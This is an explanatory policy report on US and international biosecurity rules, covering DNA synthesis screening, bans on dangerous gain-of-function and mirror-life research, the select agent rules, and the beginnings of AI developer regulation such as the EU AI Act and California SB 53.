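Screening by function means checking what a sequence would do, whatever it looks like. The American rules were due to move in this direction on 13 October 2026, by widening the definition of a sequence of concern to include sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they did not come from a listed agent. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to do this.

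The wider definition would still have depended on existing knowledge, since somebody has to discover that a sequence contributes to disease before a supplier can look for it. Predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does is harder. The company Radical Numerics says its AI model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to a Wired article summarized in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. If independent tests confirm this, such models could be very useful. Suppliers would still need to know how often they raise false alarms, because a model that catches every threat but flags one order in ten would be too expensive to use.

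### From voluntary screening to a federal framework

In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from chemical ingredients, which showed that synthetic DNA could be misused. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the federal government. Private organizations developed the first screening software in the mid-2000s. In 2006 the Guardian bought a short fragment of smallpox DNA by mail order (The Scientist, *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*). Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common procedure for checking sequences and customers.

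The government then set out voluntary standards in HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), after a public consultation that drew only 22 individual responses. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, defended the voluntary approach, arguing that regulations take a long time to write and are hard to revise when technology changes. In 2023 HHS replaced the guidance with *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*, which also addressed users of the material.

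When screening is voluntary, companies that skip it save money and gain an advantage over more careful competitors, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) argues. In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) tried to correct this with a framework that used the government's power as a funder of research. Scientists with federal life-science grants would have to buy from suppliers that screened, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. OSTP defined suppliers broadly, to include university facilities that make DNA for their own researchers, contract research companies, and cloud laboratories, which run automated experiments for remote customers.

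However, the framework relied heavily on trust. A supplier could qualify by publishing a statement that it complied, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*.

Important parts of the framework took effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed the government to revise or replace it. The August 2025 deadline passed with no replacement, and it was unclear what suppliers should do in the meantime. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* says the administration had "nixed" the framework, while Ram still treated the framework's October 2026 deadline as real.

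Pressure for a law grew during the delay. In June 2026, researchers, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping in a letter reprinted as GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a page from one of the organizers. The request was easy for AI companies to make because most of the cost would fall on companies that make synthetic DNA, but leaders of American companies in that industry signed too.

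### The national policy of November 2026

The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (which officials also call NSTM-6), came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. It requires anyone who receives federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and DNA-making machines only from certified "Adherent Suppliers", according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a non-profit that campaigns for wider screening.

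| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest stretch to screen | 200 nucleotides, due to fall to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Choice of software | The supplier's own | Only a screener verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| Proof of compliance | The supplier's own statement | Certification, with NIST testing screeners and suppliers |
| Machines that make DNA | Checks on the buyer | The machine must also refuse unauthorized jobs |
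| Reports of suspicious orders | From suppliers | From suppliers and directly from screeners |
| Records | Relevant records | Kept for at least eight years |

A *screener* here is the software or service that checks sequences. NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the method for identifying them, and will carry out *red-teaming*, in which testers act as attackers to find weaknesses. NIST's role is probably the most important change from 2024, because two suppliers could both claim to screen while one used far weaker software than the other.

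The lower length limit partly closes an old gap, since a supplier that checks only long stretches may miss a dangerous sequence ordered in pieces. But short stretches are more likely to turn up in harmless organisms, so suppliers will probably have more false alarms to investigate. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in Science, reports that Kevin Esvelt still considers the limit of 50 too high, because someone could spread an order for shorter pieces among several suppliers.

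Direct reporting could help with orders split among suppliers, because one screening service may work for many of them. How much it helps will depend on how much information the rules let the service combine, and customers will want to protect their commercial secrets.

NTI explains that violating the policy can also bring an immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility for more. Under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government, compliance affects whether an institution gets paid. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to control how their laboratories buy DNA.

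Esvelt expects that control to place a heavy burden on the staff who oversee biological safety at research institutions. *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* (2025) had already warned that rules about individual sequences could overburden institutions with few resources. A small college that can't hire a specialist, as a large university can, may have to add the job to someone's existing duties.

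The government will phase in the requirements over 340 days, ending in October 2027. Before then, NIST has to write standards, verify screeners and set up its tests. NTI reports that these duties are "subject to the availability of funding". In the Science report, Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening as real progress but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work in so little time. If NIST falls behind, the government will have to choose between delaying the rules and accepting screeners that nobody has properly tested.

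### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A *benchtop synthesizer* makes DNA in the user's own laboratory. The user does not have to order each sequence from a company, so the checks that companies ordinarily run on orders do not apply.

Benchtop machines appeal to researchers far from the large suppliers. *DNA Script expands global access to on-demand DNA synthesis with distributor agreements*, a manufacturer's announcement in The Scientist, describes new distributors in Latin America, South Korea and Japan. DNA Script says its machine can make short, single strands of DNA in a few hours and reduce dependence on overseas suppliers. That independence helps scientists who would otherwise wait weeks for a delivery, but it also makes the machines hard to govern.

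The 2024 framework required manufacturers to check who was buying a machine. But a customer who passes that check can later misuse the machine, sell it or let someone else use it. The new policy therefore requires the machine to block any job that a verified screener has not authorized. The policy allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST must verify. Some laboratories may need to work offline because they have poor connections or handle confidential designs, but an offline machine may use an outdated list of dangerous sequences.

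Older machines are a larger problem. Gronvall points out that the policy covers only new machines, while many without these controls are already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines but does not require them to. Owners have little reason to trade a working machine for a more restricted one unless the offer is generous, and the people a government worries about most are the least likely to accept. The gap should shrink as old machines wear out, but that could take years.

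### What Congress and California could add

The policy's greatest weakness is that it depends on federal research funding, which a bioterrorist is unlikely to use to buy DNA. It does not cover companies, individuals or privately funded laboratories. NTI says certified suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, but also that nothing requires a supplier to screen its private customers, so the duty seems to cover only sales to federally funded buyers. Suppliers that sell only to private customers do not need certification.

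The policy could still have some effect on private buyers. A supplier that has already paid for verified software may find it simplest to screen everyone, and Esvelt hopes that many will. But following up on flags costs more than the software, and a supplier would save staff time by doing it only for the customers the rules cover.

A law could remove that choice, and it would be harder for a later president to reverse. Several bills would remove the choice partly or entirely.

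| Bill | Main provisions | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| S. 3741, Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Mandatory screening of orders and customers, with audits and adversarial tests | Introduced in the Senate on 29 January 2026 |
| H.R. 10197 | Security rules for DNA and RNA synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce | Introduced on 31 August 2026 and sent to the House Energy and Commerce Committee |
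| H.R. 3029, Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act | Best practices and technical standards for screening | Moved from the House to the Senate on 21 July 2026 |
| California AB 1864 | Similar requirements to S. 3741, within the state | Still a bill when Gammack wrote about it in 2026 |

S. 3741, a bill from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by every supplier that sells to American customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* adds that NIST would run a "sandbox" for testing biosecurity tools, and that the government would have to review its existing powers over biotechnology and plan how to fill the gaps. The sandbox and NTI's suggestion that Commerce revise its rules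 every two years are sensible responses to the complaint that regulation cannot keep up with technology.

PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists the House bill as bipartisan. ChinaTalk describes a House bill from the Republican August Pfluger and the Democrat Chrissy Houlahan, apparently the same one, as narrower than the Senate's. According to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025), H.R. 3029 has advanced furthest, but it concerns the development of standards, which don't help much if suppliers can ignore them.

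All three federal bills will expire if they do not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI recommends merging S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 and passing the combined bill early in the next Congress, where it would have to be reintroduced. It also wants the law to cover resellers and makers of benchtop machines, and to provide for testing screeners against sequences designed with AI.

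California could act sooner, and its public universities already have purchasing rules that go beyond the federal ones. But state law is limited because customers can order from anywhere in the country. Gammack credits California for trying but worries that different rules in each state would be hard to administer and easy to avoid.

### Why DNA companies ask for regulation

Gammack observes that suppliers of synthetic DNA ask the government to regulate them, which companies seldom do. He calls the present arrangement largely an honour system. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. A competitor that does not screen can take the order, and if its carelessness leads to a disaster, the whole industry will suffer.

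Gronvall made a related argument in 2019, that federally funded researchers should have to buy from suppliers that screen orders. This would give companies that screen an advantage in attracting customers. The 2026 policy largely does what she proposed.

Large suppliers may also support strict rules because they would be harder on small competitors, since much of the cost of compliance is the same whether a company fills a thousand orders or a million. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, as a risk. The companies' argument could still be right, but this risk is a good reason for NIST, rather than the largest suppliers, to set the tests, and for small companies to have access to cheap screening software.

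The Common Mechanism is a free software tool for finding sequences of concern, which experts in DNA synthesis and biosecurity helped to develop. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* presents it as a way to reduce the costs that keep suppliers from screening, particularly outside the countries with the largest DNA industries. Suppliers that use the tool still need employees to investigate suspicious customers.

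### Whether American rules will spread

Britain began with voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act of December 2025 would create legal duties for companies that sell synthetic DNA in the European Union, but the European Parliament and the member states must approve it first. Hopkins also lists New Zealand as having its own initiative.

China matters more than any of these for the success of American rules. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk. If Chinese suppliers screened orders less strictly than American ones, customers could avoid the American rules by ordering from China. ChinaTalk recommends that the US and China discuss screening in their talks on AI, because it would require little of either side.

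Hopkins suggests that foreign suppliers could screen orders without a treaty, to gain access to the American market. The United States funds much biological research, and a foreign company that wants to sell to American-funded laboratories will need certification. Once the company has paid for screening, it may apply the same procedure everywhere.

This seems plausible for large exporters, but there are reasons to doubt that it would lead to worldwide screening. A small supplier with only local customers has nothing to gain from American certification. A larger one could screen its American orders more carefully than its other orders, which the policy allows even suppliers in the United States to do. The BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal business with certain Chinese biotechnology companies, also gives a company that expects to be among them little reason to invest in federal certification.

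A few suppliers that do not screen could undo much of the benefit of screening. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen orders and customers, and that 90% will correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If exactly 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those recognized a particular dangerous order, 72% of all suppliers would stop it. A buyer who tried one supplier at random would have a 28% chance of getting the order accepted, and a buyer who tried three would have about a 63% chance that at least one would accept it.

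The calculation assumes that a refusal has no consequences. If suppliers promptly reported every refusal to the police, the buyer would have a 72% chance of being reported on the first attempt. Reporting therefore matters about as much as the number of suppliers that screen, but it works across borders only if governments share what they learn.

Buyers may also not choose suppliers at random. Monrad and colleagues want policies to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. Certification makes this hard, because honest researchers need to know which suppliers are certified, and that information suggests which ones are not. Random tests of all suppliers, with the detailed results kept private, might preserve some of the uncertainty.

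Wider adoption will probably depend on cheap screening as well as access to the American market. Hindustan Times argues that India, whose large pharmaceutical industry is used to foreign inspections, could provide affordable updates and checks for laboratories in poorer countries. Hopkins recommends using international technical standards and expanding the American companies that screen on behalf of suppliers. These measures could reach suppliers that never sell to American universities.

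### Other routes to a dangerous pathogen

Even perfect screening everywhere would leave other ways to obtain a pathogen. Gronvall worries that the new policy focuses on synthetic DNA when scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. Some pathogens are also available in nature or in laboratory collections.

Screening is most useful against agents that an attacker could not easily get another way, such as viruses that survive only in a few secure laboratories and new ones that exist only as computer designs. Because AI helps most with design, the forecasters had reason to expect that screening and AI safeguards together would remove most of the risk that AI adds. But they assumed that screening would be mandatory, and it still is not for private buyers in the United States.

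Gronvall supports screening as one measure among many. She would put more resources into vaccines and preparing hospitals, which would help in a pandemic whether it came from nature or a laboratory.

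## Limits on dangerous research

DNA screening should catch customers who have no good reason for their orders. It does little to stop a qualified scientist from making a pathogen more dangerous in a proper laboratory, with permission, to learn how it works. The pathogen could escape, as the foot-and-mouth virus did from a laboratory in Britain, or the published paper could show someone else what to make.

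*Gain-of-function research* gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it is uncontroversial, but work that could make a pathogen more dangerous is disputed. Scientists can agree among themselves to stop such work, though the agreement binds only those who accept it. A government can refuse to fund the work, but this restricts only researchers who want its money. A law can punish anyone who does the work without a licence. It binds everyone in the country, but it takes the longest to write and is the hardest to change.

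### Asilomar and the recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and some worried about what the resulting organisms might do. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until somebody had assessed the risks, and biologists apparently complied.

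In February 1975, about seven months into the voluntary pause, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to end it. Most were biologists, but some were lawyers and journalists. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In 1976, within two years of the letter, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines. Institutions must follow them as a condition of NIH funding, according to the agency's comparison of its current and proposed rules (NIH 2026).

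The feared harms did not appear, so NIH relaxed the guidelines over the following years. Asilomar's organizers left biological weapons off the agenda, so the conference is better evidence that scientists can manage accidents than that they can regulate themselves, although people often cite it as proof of self-regulation.

The guidelines still apply, but they cover only work with altered or synthetic genetic material, so a laboratory that grows a natural pathogen can fall outside them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a replacement that would cover all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research. NIH was still considering the draft in late November 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes.

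A later pause, in research on H5N1 bird flu, did less to settle disagreement. In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a form of the virus that could pass between mammals. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that H5N1 researchers then voluntarily stopped work until January 2013. They resumed without having persuaded their critics, and the argument about whether such experiments are worth the risk has continued since.

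### The campaign against mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Living things use almost exclusively one form of each. Their proteins are made of "left-handed" amino acids, and most of their key sugars are "right-handed". *Mirror life* would be an organism with all of these molecules in the opposite form, but no such organism exists.

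The danger of mirror bacteria is that immune systems and enzymes depend on the shapes of molecules and often cannot act on mirror-image versions. The viruses that normally keep bacteria in check might not be able to infect mirror bacteria either. Mirror bacteria would find less food than ordinary bacteria, but if they coped with that, they might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them.

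In December 2024 a group of scientists warned about mirror organisms in the journal Science and published a 299-page technical report with the evidence. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* says that several of them had previously regarded creating such organisms as a long-term goal. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four principal investigators on a major federal grant for mirror-cell research, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*. Scientists who give up their own projects over a risk are unusually credible, since they gain nothing by exaggerating it.

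The case against mirror bacteria is still theoretical. KZ24 News' *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (2026) reports that British scientific advisers think a reversed structure might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also make it harder for it to infect ordinary cells. Testing this directly would require making a mirror bacterium, which the scientists want to prevent.

The 2024 group thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that it is ten to thirty years away. Scientists have since met in Manchester, at the Pasteur Institute and, in September 2026, in Singapore. Mint reports that the pause has held.

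John Glass, a synthetic biologist, says that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. Ireland (2026), who quotes him in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, adds that preventing it is harder than it sounds. Much of the difficulty is deciding which research to restrict. Single mirror molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and most campaigners want that research to continue. But better tools for making mirror molecules also bring scientists closer to making a mirror cell. Some scientists think it is too early for a ban, and by September 2026 no government had passed a law against mirror life, according to Huxiu's Chinese translation of a report in Science.

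Mint attributes the pause to five conditions. Researchers agreed that the harm would be impossible to contain, and their field was small enough to coordinate. No company had invested in mirror organisms, and no state had staked its position on making one first. The pioneers were also willing to abandon their own work. Another possible explanation is that nobody could yet make a mirror bacterium, in which case the pause won't really be tested until somebody can.

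Research on dangerous flu viruses meets few of the five conditions. Researchers disagree about the danger, and they work in many countries, often with public support. Governments have therefore relied on their control of research funding.

### American funding rules from 2014 to 2025

In September 2014 the American government told universities to review dual-use research on 15 listed agents. A list lets scientists see at once whether it covers their project. But as the Associated Press pointed out in *US issues new rules for university germ research* (2014), this one omitted SARS and MERS, two coronaviruses that had recently jumped to people.

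A month later, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading through the air between mammals. NIH lifted the pause three years later, in December 2017, and required an extra review before any decision to fund such work, according to *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017). Klotz and Koblentz, two arms-control specialists, called the principles behind the new rules reasonable but thought the review process could be stronger.

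Covid-19 reopened the debate over risky pathogen research, partly because the United States had funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan. In May 2024 the White House replaced its short list of pathogens with broad categories and added threats to crops and livestock, according to ASCP's *White House Announces Tighter Regulations For Research On Dangerous Microbes And Toxins* (2024). More studies would need special review, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) noted that the rules were narrower than an earlier proposal.

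The day before those rules were due to take effect in May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, the same order that halted the DNA screening framework. According to a notice reproduced by the University of Maine, NIH then ended support for dangerous gain-of-function projects by foreign organizations in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest until a new policy was ready.

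### What the July 2026 policy forbids

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, and NIH announced it on 28 July. It replaces the earlier federal policies on dual-use research and pandemic pathogens. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, described the policy as the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

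The prohibition applies to federal funding. It covers research on a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms;
- disrupting immunity or a vaccine's effect;
- making the agent resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
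- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system or trade losses in an important farm commodity.

None of this depends on the pathogen's name, which completes the move, begun in 2024, away from lists of pathogens. An outcome test can cover a virus that was unknown when officials wrote the rule, but it requires someone to predict how an experiment will turn out.

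The policy therefore has a middle category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, for work that experts would judge to have a non-trivial chance of producing one of the outcomes. An agency may fund such work only after reviewers have confirmed that it does not meet the full definition.

The policy exempts purely computational work, even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The policy applies once somebody proposes to make the design in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration's AI Action Plan warned a year earlier that AI could open new ways to make harmful pathogens. For now, an interagency group will only monitor this area. Governments could go further by limiting biological training data, as the next section discusses.

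### Who reviews, and what a violation costs

Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist on a project must state in writing whether it could be dangerous gain-of-function research. If it might be, a committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution helps weigh the risks and benefits. The scientist and the committee later prepare a plan to make sure the work never becomes dangerous gain-of-function research. A single national review body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation, or 30 days in urgent cases, and the funding agency decides.

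Bhattacharya wrote that agencies would no longer grade their own work, according to Huxiu. That is an improvement, though the agencies jointly set up the new body and government officials will sit on it. The body may also audit up to a quarter of the projects whose scientists answered "no". A random audit would therefore miss at least three-quarters of false answers.

Federal agencies may not fund any life-science research, dangerous or not, in a "country of concern", or by a listed institution or person outside the United States. Huxiu names China as one such country. In other countries, research that could threaten public health or security requires a check that the foreign laboratory meets American safety standards. Ending funding makes it less likely that Americans will fund research that causes an accident abroad, but it also removes whatever influence the funding gave them over safety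 there.

An institution that breaks the rules can face the same penalties as under NSTM-6, the national policy on DNA screening. These include losing federal life-science funding for up to five years and, Mondaq warns, lawsuits under the False Claims Act. A scientist whose project unexpectedly produces a prohibited result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to recognize such a result, even through an honest mistake, can also lose funding.

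Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue detailed guidance. A week later Harvard Medical School's list still showed none from NIH, and the suspended projects were still on hold.

### The dispute over vague definitions

Many microbiologists support oversight but say they cannot tell what the policy forbids. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) says the line between dangerous and "potential" research is ambiguous and the penalties are high. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thinks the policy is meant to "put a chill" on infectious-disease research. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford, says it could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" (both quoted in Reardon 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Lipsitch's doubts carry particular weight because he has long wanted stricter controls on this research.

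The 2025 suspensions give the critics some evidence. Huxiu reports that NIH paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and usually responds to antibiotics, so scientists do not generally expect it to cause a dangerous outbreak. Some other projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses. Gronvall adds that scientists often cannot predict what an experiment will produce, and that they run it to find out.

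The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson defends the policy. In *Headwinds and harm*, he separates research on dangerous natural viruses, which he considers a duty, from work that makes viruses more dangerous. He challenges opponents to name one diagnostic test, drug or vaccine that such work has helped to develop. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, he denies that the seven categories are new, tracing most of them to the Fink report, a 2004 American study of dual-use research. He also argues that no list could cover everything biologists might try.

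His challenge is a good answer to anyone who wants to repeat the bird flu experiments, but not to the tuberculosis researchers, who complain that a rule aimed at those experiments has stopped theirs. Allen Segal of ASM said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that he would rather see money go into safer facilities and training. That would reduce accidents, but it would not stop others from copying a published method.

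RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria for what counts as dangerous. This seems the most practical response. Agencies could also publish worked examples, including projects they cleared. Reviewers badly need both the criteria and the examples for research that leads to medical treatments, because a footnote in the policy tells them to weigh its benefits, but the main text bans dangerous research outright.

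### The gap for privately funded research

As with DNA screening, a funding rule does little to restrain people who do not need the funding. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) noted that cryptocurrency billionaires had funded pandemic research, and that the 2024 rules did not directly regulate privately funded work.

The July 2026 policy narrows the gap slightly. A university that takes federal life-science money must look for dangerous projects funded from other sources and report them every year. The policy encourages the university to stop these projects but does not clearly require it to. A company with no federal money has no duty to comply, but the policy warns that ignoring it may count against the company if it applies for funding later.

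The policy states in a footnote that ending all such research would take a new law. The 2025 executive order had called for a plan to control research without federal funding by 1 November 2025. That deadline passed, and the following April the Washington Examiner's *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments* criticized this and called for a statute. Britain shows that a broader law is feasible. Its rules on genetically modified organisms apply to both private and public laboratories, and the riskier work needs official consent.

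### The select agent rules and what they cost

The United States already licenses work with certain pathogens and toxins, regardless of who funds it. The *select agent rules* cover several dozen of them, including anthrax and Ebola. Congress first regulated transfers of these agents in 1996, after a man with extremist ties ordered plague bacteria by mail. It extended the rules to possession after letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001.

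A laboratory that wants to keep a listed agent must register with the federal government, secure the material, keep records and accept inspections. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. Unregistered possession is punishable by up to five years in prison. The July 2026 policy leaves these rules in place.

Rules that require a licence to work with listed agents can miss dangerous experiments on unlisted ones. The virus that causes Covid-19, for example, is not on the list, although some hybrids of it with the original SARS virus are. Licensing also doesn't prevent misuse by people who already have a licence. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist with authorized access to anthrax, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He died before any trial.

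Beatrice Dias and colleagues tried to measure how much the rules hindered science in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (PNAS, 2010). They compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the rules tightened, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium outside the rules, as a control. Research on the listed agents grew after 2002, with more papers, authors and collaboration between organizations. But each million dollars of funding produced far fewer papers, so by that measure research on the two agents became roughly two to five times as expensive. Authors also entered and left the field faster than those who studied *Klebsiella*.

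The rules probably explain only part of that increase. The anthrax letters also led to much more funding for biodefence, and new money often goes into buildings and equipment before it produces papers. If funding rose tenfold and the number of papers tripled, for example, papers per dollar would fall by 70% even without any new rules. *Klebsiella* research had no comparable surge in funding, so using it as a control cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the funding. Counting papers also leaves out unpublished work and any attacks or accidents that the rules prevented.

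The fivefold figure is therefore better treated as a rough upper limit on the burden than as an estimate. Background checks and inspections still take time and money, and a law that licensed experiments by their possible outcomes would cover many laboratories that hold no listed agent. Congress could limit this burden by requiring a licence only for the most clearly dangerous experiments, such as making a flu virus spread more easily between mammals, regardless of who funds them.

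## Rules for AI developers and for biological AI models

The July 2026 policy on dangerous research exempts most computational work, so a government that wants to intervene before a design reaches the laboratory has to regulate the companies and universities that build the AI models.

Most of these rules follow the same sequence. The government decides which models to cover, and the developer tests them for dangerous abilities. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer must add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and protection against theft. The developer then reports serious incidents, an outsider audits its work, and the government punishes violations. An early mistake can undermine the later steps, because a developer whose tests miss a danger has no reason to add safeguards against it.

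### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act is the most complete version of this sequence in force. Since August 2025, it has required developers of *general-purpose models*, which can do a wide range of tasks, to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their models' training data, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can add others. Developers must test these models, including by trying to provoke harmful behavior, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

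In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that turns these general duties into steps. Signing is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must show another way that they comply. Signatories must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For biology, they must consider whether the model would help more people carry out an attack or make its effects worse. They must decide in advance how much risk they will accept and then test the model, normally with help from outside evaluators. If the risk is too high, they must hold the model back until safeguards reduce it. They also report the results to the Commission.

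The code lets each developer propose its own limits. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold and OpenAI's "High" rating describe different levels of danger, so two companies could both follow the code and still protect equally dangerous models differently.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But its evaluation unit has only 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), so it will have to rely mostly on what the companies tell it.

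### State laws in the United States

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, so several states have written their own laws for *frontier* models, the most capable ones at a given time.

| Law | Who is covered | What it requires | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, with extra duties for those whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | A published safety plan and a report on each new model; reports of critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger; protection for whistleblowers | 1 January 2026 |
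| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, on much the same definition as California's | A published safety plan; incident reports within 72 hours; oversight by a new state office | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Safety audits as well as plans and incident reports | Already enacted by October 2026 |

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It lists expert-level help with a biological weapon as one of the dangers. The law therefore covers attacks far smaller than the pandemics that RAND's layered plan is meant to stop.

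SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. A company has to publish a plan and follow it, but no state official decides whether the plan is good enough. Audits like those in Illinois can reveal whether a company ignores its own plan. They help less if the plan is weak, since an auditor who checks only for compliance would pass any company that followed it. Auditors also need vetting, and California passed laws in October 2026 that create a process for validating them, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

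For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, equal to about ten minutes of that company's revenue.

Technology companies prefer a single national set of AI rules. Their trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws on every subject, so it is a poor guide to the cost of frontier rules that apply to a handful of companies. The Trump administration has tried to override state laws through an executive order and other documents, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)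 points out that none of them is a statute.

### The federal government's voluntary approach

President Trump set out the federal approach to testing on 2 June in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It asks developers to give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before wider release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Prairie Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026).

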